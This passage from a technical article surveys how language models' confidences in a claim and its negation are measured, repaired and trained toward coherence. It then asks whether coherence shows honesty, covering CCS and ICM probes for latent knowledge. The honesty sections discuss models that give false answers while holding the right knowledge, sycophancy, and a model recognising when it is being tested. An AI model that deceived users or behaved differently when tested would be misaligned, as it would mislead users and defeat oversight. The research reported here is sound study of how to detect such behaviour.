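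To test this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin took 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had Qwen3-8B judge ten answers to each. The total confidence was higher on average when the model's first answer was wrong. Some of the totals for these questions were near 0, as they should be if the model can detect that it lacks the answer, but others were very high. The same difference appeared with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, and with claims from biographies.

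A wrong answer is only a rough sign of ignorance, since models also make lucky guesses and hold firm misconceptions. A high total also doesn't prove that the probabilities were scaled up by multiplication. With the values used earlier, the pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths proposed turns a probability θ into 0.8θ + 0.1. Ten rival answers whose probabilities sum to 1 would then have a total of 1.8, and the right repair would be to subtract 0.1 from each and divide by 0.8. But that pull can't explain the answers about the Mufti, because it never produces a confidence above 0.9.

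#### Gains in calibration

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with several other methods that need no training. They allowed ten calls for each method that relies on repeated calls, and DINCO used five for distractors and five for samples. In the table, the first number is the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. The second is discrimination, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

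| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.240; 0.817 | 0.547; 0.644 | 0.433; 0.625 |
| Ten guesses with probabilities in one prompt | 0.341; 0.604 | 0.338; 0.632 | Not reported |
| Probability of generating the answer | 0.149; 0.819 | 0.263; 0.800 | Not reported |
| Self-consistency | 0.236; 0.785 | 0.220; 0.750 | 0.162; 0.771 |
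| Division by the weighted total only | 0.171; 0.853 | 0.164; 0.729 | 0.191; 0.681 |
| DINCO | 0.097; 0.879 | 0.089; 0.786 | 0.076; 0.767 |

DINCO's calibration error, averaged over the models tested on each dataset, was lower than the best alternative's by 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on biographies. Even with 100 samples, self-consistency was less well calibrated than DINCO with ten calls.

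The gains were not uniform. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, division alone raised the calibration error from 0.153 to 0.194, and only averaging with self-consistency lowered it, to 0.065. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, division alone gave a lower error than the full method (0.084 against 0.177).

The overlap weights also matter because, without them, several versions of the same answer can inflate the total. Dividing by that inflated total gave Qwen3-8B an error of 0.358 on TriviaQA, worse than with no correction. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses a simpler correction that compares an answer with its distractors but has no overlap weights, so it probably depends more on the distractors being distinct.

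A low score after division doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. When asked what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun". It gave equal confidence to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and division cut its confidence in the gun from 1.00 to 0.17. The low score correctly showed that the model was guessing, but its answer was close to the reference answer, "A machine gun".

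### Asking once instead of twice

Another way to get numbers that sum to 1 is to ask about both statements in one prompt. This made one model more coherent in the tests described earlier. But suppose the checker, which separately gives 0.7 for the claim and 0.6 for its negation, keeps its answer for whichever statement comes first and subtracts it from 1 to get the other. Its confidence in the claim is then 0.7 if the claim comes first and 0.4 if the negation does. Averaging over both orders gives 0.55, the same as averaging 0.7 and 1 − 0.6 from the separate answers, so the joint prompt adds no information in that case.

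Asking for all the probabilities in one prompt can even make them less accurate. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues had eight models estimate the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another. A typical question was how likely lung cancer is in a smoker. For seven of the eight models, asking about each possible state separately and dividing each answer by the sum of the answers gave estimates closer to the published probabilities than asking for the whole distribution at once. Nafar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake can distort the later numbers because a model generates each number based partly on the earlier ones.

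The prompt that asks for ten guesses, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin took from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), has a similar weakness. They argue that it hides useful evidence, because only asking about each candidate separately reveals that the model would have accepted almost any of them.

The editor could also replace the two yes/no questions with one choice: "Which is true: (a) the source supports the sentence, or (b) it does not?" The software rescales the probabilities of the two options to sum to 1, so they can't break the complement rule. They can still be wrong, for example if the model gives extra probability to whichever option comes first. Asking again with the options swapped and averaging each option's two probabilities reduces this bias.

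A model's confidence in a label on a choice question doesn't reveal its confidence in that label on a yes/no question. Li and colleagues asked Jev and Qwen which of three labels applied, and also asked a separate yes/no question about each label. The two confidences in a label differed on average by 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first-token readout. Dividing the three yes/no confidences by their sum reduced Qwen's gap to 0.085 but raised Jev's to 0.096. An audit they cite found a similar gap of 0.125 for Jev on two-option choices.

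An editor who always uses the same choice question gets usable probabilities and never sees the contradiction. But if other people put their own yes/no questions to the same checker, the answers they get can still conflict with each other and with the editor's. A cut-off that works for one question format may also fail for another, and TypeSafe's own guidance warns against reusing one across formats.

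### Testing a repair

A repair works if its confidences beat the raw ones in accuracy, calibration and discrimination on claims that the tester didn't use to choose it. Those claims should include new topics, since Jev's errors on negations changed direction between two datasets. A sum of 1 is no evidence that a repair worked, because every repair here that returns a pair guarantees that sum, as would replacing every answer with 0.5.

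Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 can show whether asking about the negation helped, but not which formula to use. Division and both kinds of averaging give the claim a probability above 0.5 exactly when P(A) is greater than P(not A), so they all give the same verdicts. Only calibration, discrimination or accuracy at a different cut-off can show a difference between them.

A method can also improve calibration while worsening discrimination. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a version of DINCO that relies on written percentages, for services that hide token probabilities. On SimpleQA, it reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.547 with raw token-based confidence to 0.161, but discrimination fell from 0.644 to 0.605. Self-consistency had a discrimination score of 0.750, so it would be the better choice for an editor deciding which sentences to check first.

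Asking about a claim and its negation takes two questions, so a fair test compares the combined answer with the average of two answers about the claim alone. Otherwise, a reduction in random noise from averaging could look like a benefit of using the negation.

The tester should also score the answer to the user's question on its own. The nearest coherent pair is guaranteed a better Brier score only for the claim and its negation together. If the claim is true, moving the checker's answers from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the total but worsens the score for the claim alone from 0.09 to about 0.20.

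This may help explain a disappointing result from Paleka and colleagues. They built ArbitrageForecaster, which generates questions related to the original one and adjusts the model's forecasts until they are consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks it was designed to satisfy, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

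## Training a model to be coherent on negations

Repairing a model's answers leaves the model as it was, so someone has to repair the next pair too. Training tries to change the model so that its separate answers fit together from the start. The simplest method adds a penalty for each claim and its negation:

(P(A) + P(not A) − 1)².

This penalty is the square of the pair deviation, d. For the encyclopedia checker's 0.7 and 0.6, d is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09. Training reduces the penalty by moving each confidence against the gradient, the rate at which the penalty rises as that confidence rises. The rate is 2d, or 0.6, for both confidences, so training lowers both equally, towards 0.55 and 0.45, whether or not A is true.

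Training changes a model's weights, which affect a first-token confidence through its logit. The push on the logit of a confidence p is 2d · p(1 − p), so it is weak when p is near 0 or 1. If the model's confidence is 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, the two pushes are about the same. If the confidences are 0.99 and 0.60, the push on the negation's logit is about 24 times as strong. If the two answers could change independently, training would lower the model's confidence in the negation and leave it nearly certain of the claim, even if the claim were false.

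Many useless models have a penalty of zero, including the earlier examples that answer 0.5 to everything or get every case backwards. Another ignores the facts and answers 0.9 to any sentence without a "not" and 0.1 to any sentence with one. To rule these out, developers add a term tied to correct answers. Let p and q be the confidences in A and not A, and let t be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The combined loss is

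λ(p + q − 1)² + μ[(p − t)² + (q − (1 − t))²],

where λ and μ set the weight of each part. With both weights at 1, the gradient for 0.7 and 0.6 now depends on the facts. If A is true, the two pushes on the 0.7 cancel out, and the 0.6 falls. If A is false, the 0.7 falls quickly and the 0.6 rises slightly.

The coherence penalty needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to claims whose truth nobody knows yet, such as that a bridge will reopen by a certain date. For claims with known answers, the developer can use the truth term, since a model that brought it to zero would also satisfy the complement rule.

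### Three ways to train on relations between answers

Pres and colleagues describe a general framework for this idea. They define a consistency function φ that scores a group of answers together, for example 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they conflict. They combine it with an ordinary objective L(θ), which scores answers one at a time and prevents trivial solutions.

With a *hard constraint*, the developer maximizes L(θ) only over models that satisfy the consistency condition exactly. Ordinary gradient training usually can't enforce such a constraint, so Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing it when the model answers, by discarding conflicting samples.

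With a *soft penalty*, the developer maximizes

L(θ) + λ · (average of φ).

Reinforcement learning can train a model to be coherent on negations by using φ as a reward, and λ determines how much worse the model may do on the ordinary objective in exchange for consistency.

The third form, *projection*, looks for the consistent distribution of answers that is closest to the model's own and moves the model towards it:

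L(θ) − min over consistent q of KL(q ‖ p_θ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. (The paper's formula has a plus sign, but its explanation requires a minus.) Developers usually approximate this in a single round by sampling answers from the model, keeping the consistent ones and fine-tuning the model on them.

The choice of φ matters a great deal for negation. Suppose φ looks at sampled yes/no answers and is 0 when the model says "yes" to one statement and "no" to the other. For answers from separate sessions, the probability of this is

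S = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

S is 0.46 for confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, but only 0.58 for 0.7 and 0.3, even though the second pair is perfectly coherent. It reaches 1 only when the model is certain that one statement is true and the other is false, so rewarding consistent samples rewards certainty. Filtering has the same effect. If a developer samples from a model with confidences of 0.7 and 0.3, keeps the consistent pairs and trains on them, the new confidences will be about 0.84 and 0.16, and another round will make them more extreme. A developer who wants coherent probabilities needs a φ that compares the probabilities directly, such as −(p + q − 1)².

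Pres and colleagues consider the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty into specifying φ and collecting related questions. They reply that language models can help with both tasks, and that judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing consistent answers. For negation, φ is simple, but a developer still has to negate each claim correctly, because a faulty negation would train the model to give wrong probabilities.

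They also accept that a model might avoid contradiction by giving overly cautious answers. To prevent this, they propose training for helpfulness at the same time, or adding consistency training afterwards while limiting how far the model can drift. They say it is an open question whether consistency would make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context. To the objection that larger models have often made hand-designed structure obsolete, they reply that their method constrains a model's outputs, not its architecture.

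Another worry is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to represent itself as a single agent, which might help it recognize when someone is testing it. Pres and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive, partly because consistency would also make deception harder to sustain. Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no training experiments of its own.

### Penalties based on betting losses

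Andrews proposes using the guaranteed betting profit L, which is |d| / 2 for a claim and its negation, as a training penalty. L pushes the sum toward 1 with the same strength at any distance, whereas the squared penalty pushes less strongly as the sum gets closer. The main advantage of L is with larger sets of events, where a developer doesn't need a separate penalty for each law of probability because L is zero only when all the answers are coherent.

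The penalty needs no labels, only events with known logical relations, which a developer can invent in large numbers. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new events based on where the first one failed, and describing each event in several ways, so that sensitivity to wording counts as incoherence. Each batch of questions should give the model one role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews hasn't trained a model with this penalty, and says it can't be the only training objective.

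In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models on betting losses and argues that better text prediction alone wouldn't make a model coherent. Suppose two writers each wrote half of the training text. One always asserts A and writes formally 70% of the time, while the other always denies A and writes formally 30% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text gives A a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Within each style, its probabilities for A and not A sum to 1. But if a user asks about A formally and about not A informally, both answers are 0.7, so they sum to 1.4, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

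Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is right to use style, since style is evidence about the author, but points out that a user's choice of style is not evidence about A. Text prediction never compares the two answers, so some other part of the training must compare them.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. All the trained versions learned the correct answers to questions about real-world facts. Some were also trained with a betting penalty, which had two parts. The first was |d| / 2 for a claim and its negation, and the second was half the difference between the model's confidences in the same claim in two question formats, one Russian and one English. Later runs added a truth term, which used the Brier score to pull confidence in both the claim and its negation towards the right answer. This term applied only to claims with a known answer, so it excluded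 claims about fictional things. The table gives averages across runs. Its deviations are twice the betting profits that the paper reports.

| Training | Median absolute pair deviation | New facts right | Chains of comparisons right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.56 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and truth term | 0.24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Facts and betting penalty, weight 1 | 0.006 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
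| All three, penalty weight 1 | 0.001 | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| All three, penalty weight 0.3 | 0.003 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent. Adding the betting penalty without the truth term nearly eliminated the deviation, but two of the four runs failed in the ways the simple penalty allows. Some confidences collapsed to 0.5, and others became extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth. The model was still learning correct answers to questions outside the penalized pairs, but that did not prevent these failures.

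With the truth term, eight of ten runs at the lower penalty weight met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The truth term may not be the only cause, because these runs also kept whichever saved version of the model scored best on a validation set, and that score included accuracy on facts. The earlier runs did not select a version this way, and no experiment tests the two changes separately.

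Comparing the truth term alone with all three parts is cleaner, because both used the same selection. The truth term reduced the deviation from 0.56 to 0.24, and adding the betting penalty reduced it to 0.003. The truth term alone did not improve agreement between the Russian and English formats. The average difference in confidence was 0.23 after training on facts, 0.27 with the truth term added, and 0.08 with the betting penalty also added.

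Results were more mixed in other models. In a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, the median deviation fell to zero, but accuracy on new facts dropped to 51% in one of four runs. Accuracy didn't collapse in four exploratory runs with other weights. In Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the median also fell to zero, but the average fell only from 0.44 to 0.15, so a minority of pairs must have remained far from a sum of 1. When Dragonevskiy tested Phi with a phrase for negation that it hadn't seen in training, its median deviation was 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the version trained only on facts.

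Finding contradictions in ordinary text is harder than computing the penalty for prepared pairs. In another experiment, a small network chose which bets to place without being given information about which claims were related. It learned to put 75% of its budget on valid bets, up from about half, and training the model against this network made it about as coherent as training against the exact penalty. But the claims came from templates, and nobody has yet tested the method on free text.

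### Logical constraints in fine-tuning

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models on logical rules about simple facts. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, given the model's confidence in each statement and treating the statements as independent. For the rule that exactly one of A and not A is true, the loss is

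−ln[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The expression in brackets is S again, so this loss also favors certainty. It is 0.78 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, still 0.54 for the coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3, and zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Calanzone and colleagues measured the share of pairs in which the model gave opposite answers to the claim and its negation. A model could do well on this measure without having probabilities that sum to 1, because it tests only the model's verdicts.

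LLaMA-2 7B was trained on facts about seven entities, such as "an albatross is a bird", and tested on facts about 85 entities. The table shows how often the model gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation, for each of four pairs of answer words.

| Training | True / false | Yes / no | Correct / incorrect | Right / wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
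| Negation rule only | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| All rules | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The average of 0.48 for the negation rule combines near-perfect results with two pairs of answer words and complete failure with the others. Training used only two pairs of answer words, probably the two that worked.

Even the perfect score for "yes" and "no" is suspect. On the rules about implications, the model scored 0.65 with "yes" and "no" and 0.35 with "right" and "wrong", where it never correctly affirmed a true fact. These scores sum to 1, as expected if the model affirmed every claim without a "not" in one format and rejected every such claim in the other. With "yes" and "no", it probably affirmed every claim without a "not" and denied every claim with one. This is the useless solution described earlier, and the negation rule alone can't prevent it because it doesn't depend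 on which claims are true.

The version with all the rules also learned whether the starting fact of each implication was true and what followed from it. It gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation far more reliably across the four formats, and its score for getting facts right (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.27 to 0.75. With the negation rule alone, that score fell to 0.22. Ordinary fine-tuning on facts did even worse on negation, giving opposite answers in only 10% of pairs. The full set of rules also helped the newer Llama 3.1 8B, whose negation score rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

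Transfer to less similar facts was weaker. In a separate experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on general entities, such as dogs and boats, and tested whether it applied their properties to narrower types of those entities. Its score for facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but the share of claims for which it gave opposite answers to the claim and its negation rose only from 0.26 to 0.42.

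The models trained on the first dataset were then tested on chains of science statements, which covered implications but not negation. The model trained on all the rules was more consistent than the untrained one only for chains at least three steps deep. For the shortest chains, its consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the untrained model and 0.51 for the model trained only on the negation rule.

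### Training on questions that contain "not"

Some models may contradict themselves because they misread "not", even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this by comparing models' answers about negated statements with probes of their activations. In two models that judged such statements poorly, supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers, but the probes had the maximum score even before fine-tuning. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly. Further training left Qwen3 unchanged and made OLMo 3 slightly worse, so training helped only the models that had misread negation.

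Yoon and colleagues investigated why models make such errors on open questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six benchmarks on facts, reasoning and images, adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each original. They counted a failure when a model answered the original question correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated one. The failure rate was 37% for Gemma 3 27B, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

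When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another of the right kind, such as a different city. They were more likely to repeat an answer to the negated question if they had been confident in it originally. This is odd, since knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should make it easier to exclude. Repetition was also more common when the original answer was the one a model most often gave to negated questions of that type. For example, a model that usually says "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will tend to fail on France.

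#### How the models process "not"

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" by copying parts of a model's activations from the original question into the negated one and vice versa. In Gemma 3 12B, their main example, the information passed from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there to the end of the question. There, "not" had a similar effect whatever the question was about. Removing this common component restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

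In the later layers, some attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, then made less use of words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". Other heads strengthened information about the kind of answer required, and groups of individual neurons promoted particular alternatives, such as "Paris". These alternatives were mostly the same whatever the original answer was, so the model was weakening "Madrid" and promoting a stock replacement rather than using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude.

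The same process took place in the failures but was weaker. When the model changed its answer, adding "not" reduced the share of attention that one attention head gave to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. In the failures, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Artificially strengthening the suppression and the alternatives corrected 42% of a set of failures, so the weakness of the process partly explains them. The link with confidence is less clear. Yoon and colleagues tested four models and found none in which the attention paths they had identified supported the original answer more strongly in failures.

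#### A stronger correction for confident answers

Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), amplifies the change that "not" already causes. For each possible first token of the answer, it calculates a target logit:

target = original + β(negated − original).

"Original" and "negated" are the token's logits without and with "not". A β of 1 leaves the negated logits unchanged. Without "not", the original answer's logit exceeds the next-highest token's by some margin. ALiT chooses the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, at which another token's logit exceeds the original answer's by at least that margin.

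Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and adding "not" changes them to 8 and 7. "Madrid" originally led by 4, so "Paris" must now lead by 4. That requires a β of about 2.7, which gives targets of 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 14 and fallen to 12, its original lead would have been 8 and β would have to be about 5.3, so a more confident original answer gets a stronger correction.

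The model then learns to match the distribution these targets define. A second term penalizes changes to its answers to the original questions. ALiT doesn't need anyone to supply a correct alternative.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, a set of factual questions. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model a specific alternative answer, taken from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer the alternative to the original answer. All three also included the term that protects answers to the original questions. The results below are percentages, and "variety" is 100 minus the share of answers taken up by the most common one.

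| Method | Changed answers, PopQA | Changed answers, other five benchmarks | Right kind of answer, other five | Variety, other five | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58 | 47 | 97 | 80 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 97 | 85 | 98 | 76 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97 | 87 | 99 | 39 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 100 | 89 | 58 | 84 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 100 | 99 | 53 | 84 | 77.4 |

The other methods changed at least as many answers as ALiT, but had worse side effects. After unlikelihood training or DPO, almost half of the changed answers on the other benchmarks were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few stock answers. When the original answer was the model's usual reply to such negated questions, fine-tuning reduced the rate of changed answers from 34% to 19%, while ALiT raised it to 40%. In the remaining cases, the rate rose from 53% to 95% with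 fine-tuning and to 67% with ALiT. Both of ALiT's rates here are well below its overall rates of 97% and 85%, so this breakdown must use different cases or weights.

General ability is measured as the average over four standard tests. According to the paper's abstract, ALiT reduces general ability less than the standard methods do, but unlikelihood training reduced it even less. ALiT's advantage is that it combines changed answers, suitable alternatives and variety. The comparison covers only one model.

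ALiT trains a model's answers to negated questions, not the probabilities it states for claims. After training, a model might correctly answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, but still give a probability of 0.7 to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and 0.6 to "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", which add up to 1.3. Yoon and colleagues did not test such pairs, so it is unknown whether ALiT would bring their sum closer to 1.

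## Judging whether a more coherent model is more honest

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training can make a model's confidence in a claim and its confidence in the negation add up to very close to 1. A model trained this way may still say things it doesn't take to be true.

A speaker is honest if they say what they believe, and truthful if what they say is true. Suppose the encyclopedia's checker misreads a newspaper cutting and concludes that it supports a sentence when it doesn't. Answering "supported" would be honest but not truthful, while answering "not supported" because the editor wants the sentence gone would be truthful but dishonest. Calibration is different from both honesty and truthfulness.

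Some researchers use "honesty" to mean calibration. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) want a model to report, before answering a question, what share of its sampled answers would be correct. They first train it to predict how often its answers agree with each other, which needs no labels. They then adjust its confidence using questions with known answers. Using 1,000 such questions worked about 98% as well as using more than 560,000.

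Confidence that matches accuracy is useful to an editor, but a dishonest model could report it too. If a model knows the answers but always gives false ones, and reports a confidence of 0 in each, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, stay closer to the ordinary meaning of honesty. They call a model dishonest when its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it. They define knowledge as whatever in the model's weights lets it make consistently successful predictions. This lets them avoid settling whether a model has beliefs, but they still need a way to identify its knowledge independently of its output.

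Asking a model about honesty won't show whether it is honest. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but it sounds absurd because people who assert something imply that they believe it. The models mostly recognized the absurdity, and mostly accepted the sentence when the speaker was only reading it aloud. But their judgments of what a speaker believes didn't match what they chose to say when given those beliefs themselves. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned that such sentences are absurd without learning the requirement that speakers believe what they assert.

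### Four checkers that all obey the complement rule

Suppose four checkers judge whether the cutting supports each of the same four sentences. It supports only sentences 1 and 2, but the editor has said that it supports only 1 and 3. Each cell gives a checker's confidence that the cutting supports the sentence, followed by the checker's confidence that it doesn't.

| Checker | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Right verdicts |
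|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 4 of 4 |
| Reverses the truth | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 of 4 |
| Repeats the editor's view | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 2 of 4 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | None |

All sixteen pairs sum to 1, so the complement rule gives no reason to prefer one checker over another. Comparing their answers with correct labels would show which checker tracks the truth, and asking again with the editor's opinion reversed would show which one repeats that opinion.

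Even with labels, we can't tell which checkers are honest. The checker that reverses the truth could be lying or sincerely mistaken about every claim, and the one that always says 0.5 could be ignorant or withholding what it knows. The honest and dishonest versions of each give the same numbers, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the model takes to be true.

### Looking for truth inside the model

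Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get that evidence from a model's activations. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a probe without labels and assumes that few of the model's features besides truth are likely to obey the complement rule.

For each question, they write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activations for both. A probe could satisfy the complement rule simply by recognizing the last word and giving 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No". To prevent this, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then turns the activations into two probabilities, p for the "Yes" text and q for the "No" text, and training minimizes the average of

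(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first part of the loss is the squared pair deviation. The second part rewards confidence, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 would otherwise have a perfect score. Of the four checkers above, the one that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and the others each have a loss of 0.01. The second part therefore rules out one checker but doesn't distinguish between the other three.

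The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each end treated as "true" and reported the better result, so a fully reversed probe would count as fully accurate. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) with six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. The averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of these datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made both labels equally common. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt than that of the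 models' own answers.

The result most relevant to honesty came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore still contained information that the answers no longer reflected. But this is weak evidence about lying. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the models, and correctly answered examples had a similar effect on UnifiedQA to wrongly answered ones, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues say they didn't test models that actively lie.

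#### Why the loss can't identify knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can minimize the CCS loss. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. If a probe gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text, the loss is

(h + 1 − h − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

Here h could be whether the cutting supports the sentence, whether the editor likes it, or whether it has an even number of letters. A second proof covers probes that aren't certain. If a probe gives 0.8 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation, a tester can reverse its verdict by changing the outputs to 0.2 and 0.7. The sum goes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from 1. The total loss also stays the same if the confidence term is made symmetrical. A tester can do this for any chosen set of questions.

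These proofs don't show that training will find a useless probe, because a simple probe on real activations can't represent every possible grouping. Which probe training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features to see whether CCS would pick them up. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

One experiment ended each film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. For contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes had learned to recognize the random word instead, some of them perfectly.

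In another experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted what Alice thought of the review instead of whether the review was positive. The prompt also said that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, so her opinion was a sensible guess at the next word. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe might only have detected whether two words in the text matched.

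A subtler experiment avoids that second problem. Alice answered a few example questions about the topics of texts, giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given, though they were mostly right about other topics.

Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answers, but the complement rule didn't lead CCS to it. The rule may have contributed little to the original results either. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS reached 71.2%, while a method that ignores the rule and looks for the direction in which the paired activations differ most reached 70.1%.

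Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same weakness, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups or famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent. Burns had suggested that the features representing consistent beliefs would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many.

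### Adding more than logic

Later researchers have mostly accepted this criticism and looked for something to add to the complement rule. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the step that removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS assumes the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge, but it may be something else.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds predictable from one another. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), maximizes

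α · Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Contradictions are cases such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. The model then trains on the labels it has produced.

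| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were correct in the first two tasks and came from crowd workers in the third. The comparison with CCS isn't quite equal, because ICM retrains the model while CCS only reads its activations, but the gains are large. Most of the gains come from predictability. The ban on contradictions mainly prevents trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label.

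ICM addresses the problem of the checker that reverses the truth, because a pretrained model has learned from ordinary text what "true" means and so assigns a lower probability to a fully reversed set of labels. But if the editor's opinions appear in the text, labels that repeat them are predictable too. Wen and colleagues did not plant rival opinions in these tasks, so their results don't show how ICM would perform in the experiments with Alice.

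They did test the opposite problem, where the model has no reason to consider the target concept. When the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. The method works only if the concept is already prominent in the model.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) finds that methods can label statements by a more prominent concept instead of by correctness. The prompt asked whether each statement in a political dataset was factually correct, yet the labels from all but one of the methods tested matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Sycophancy also seemed to interfere with the methods more than punctuation or grammatical tense did.

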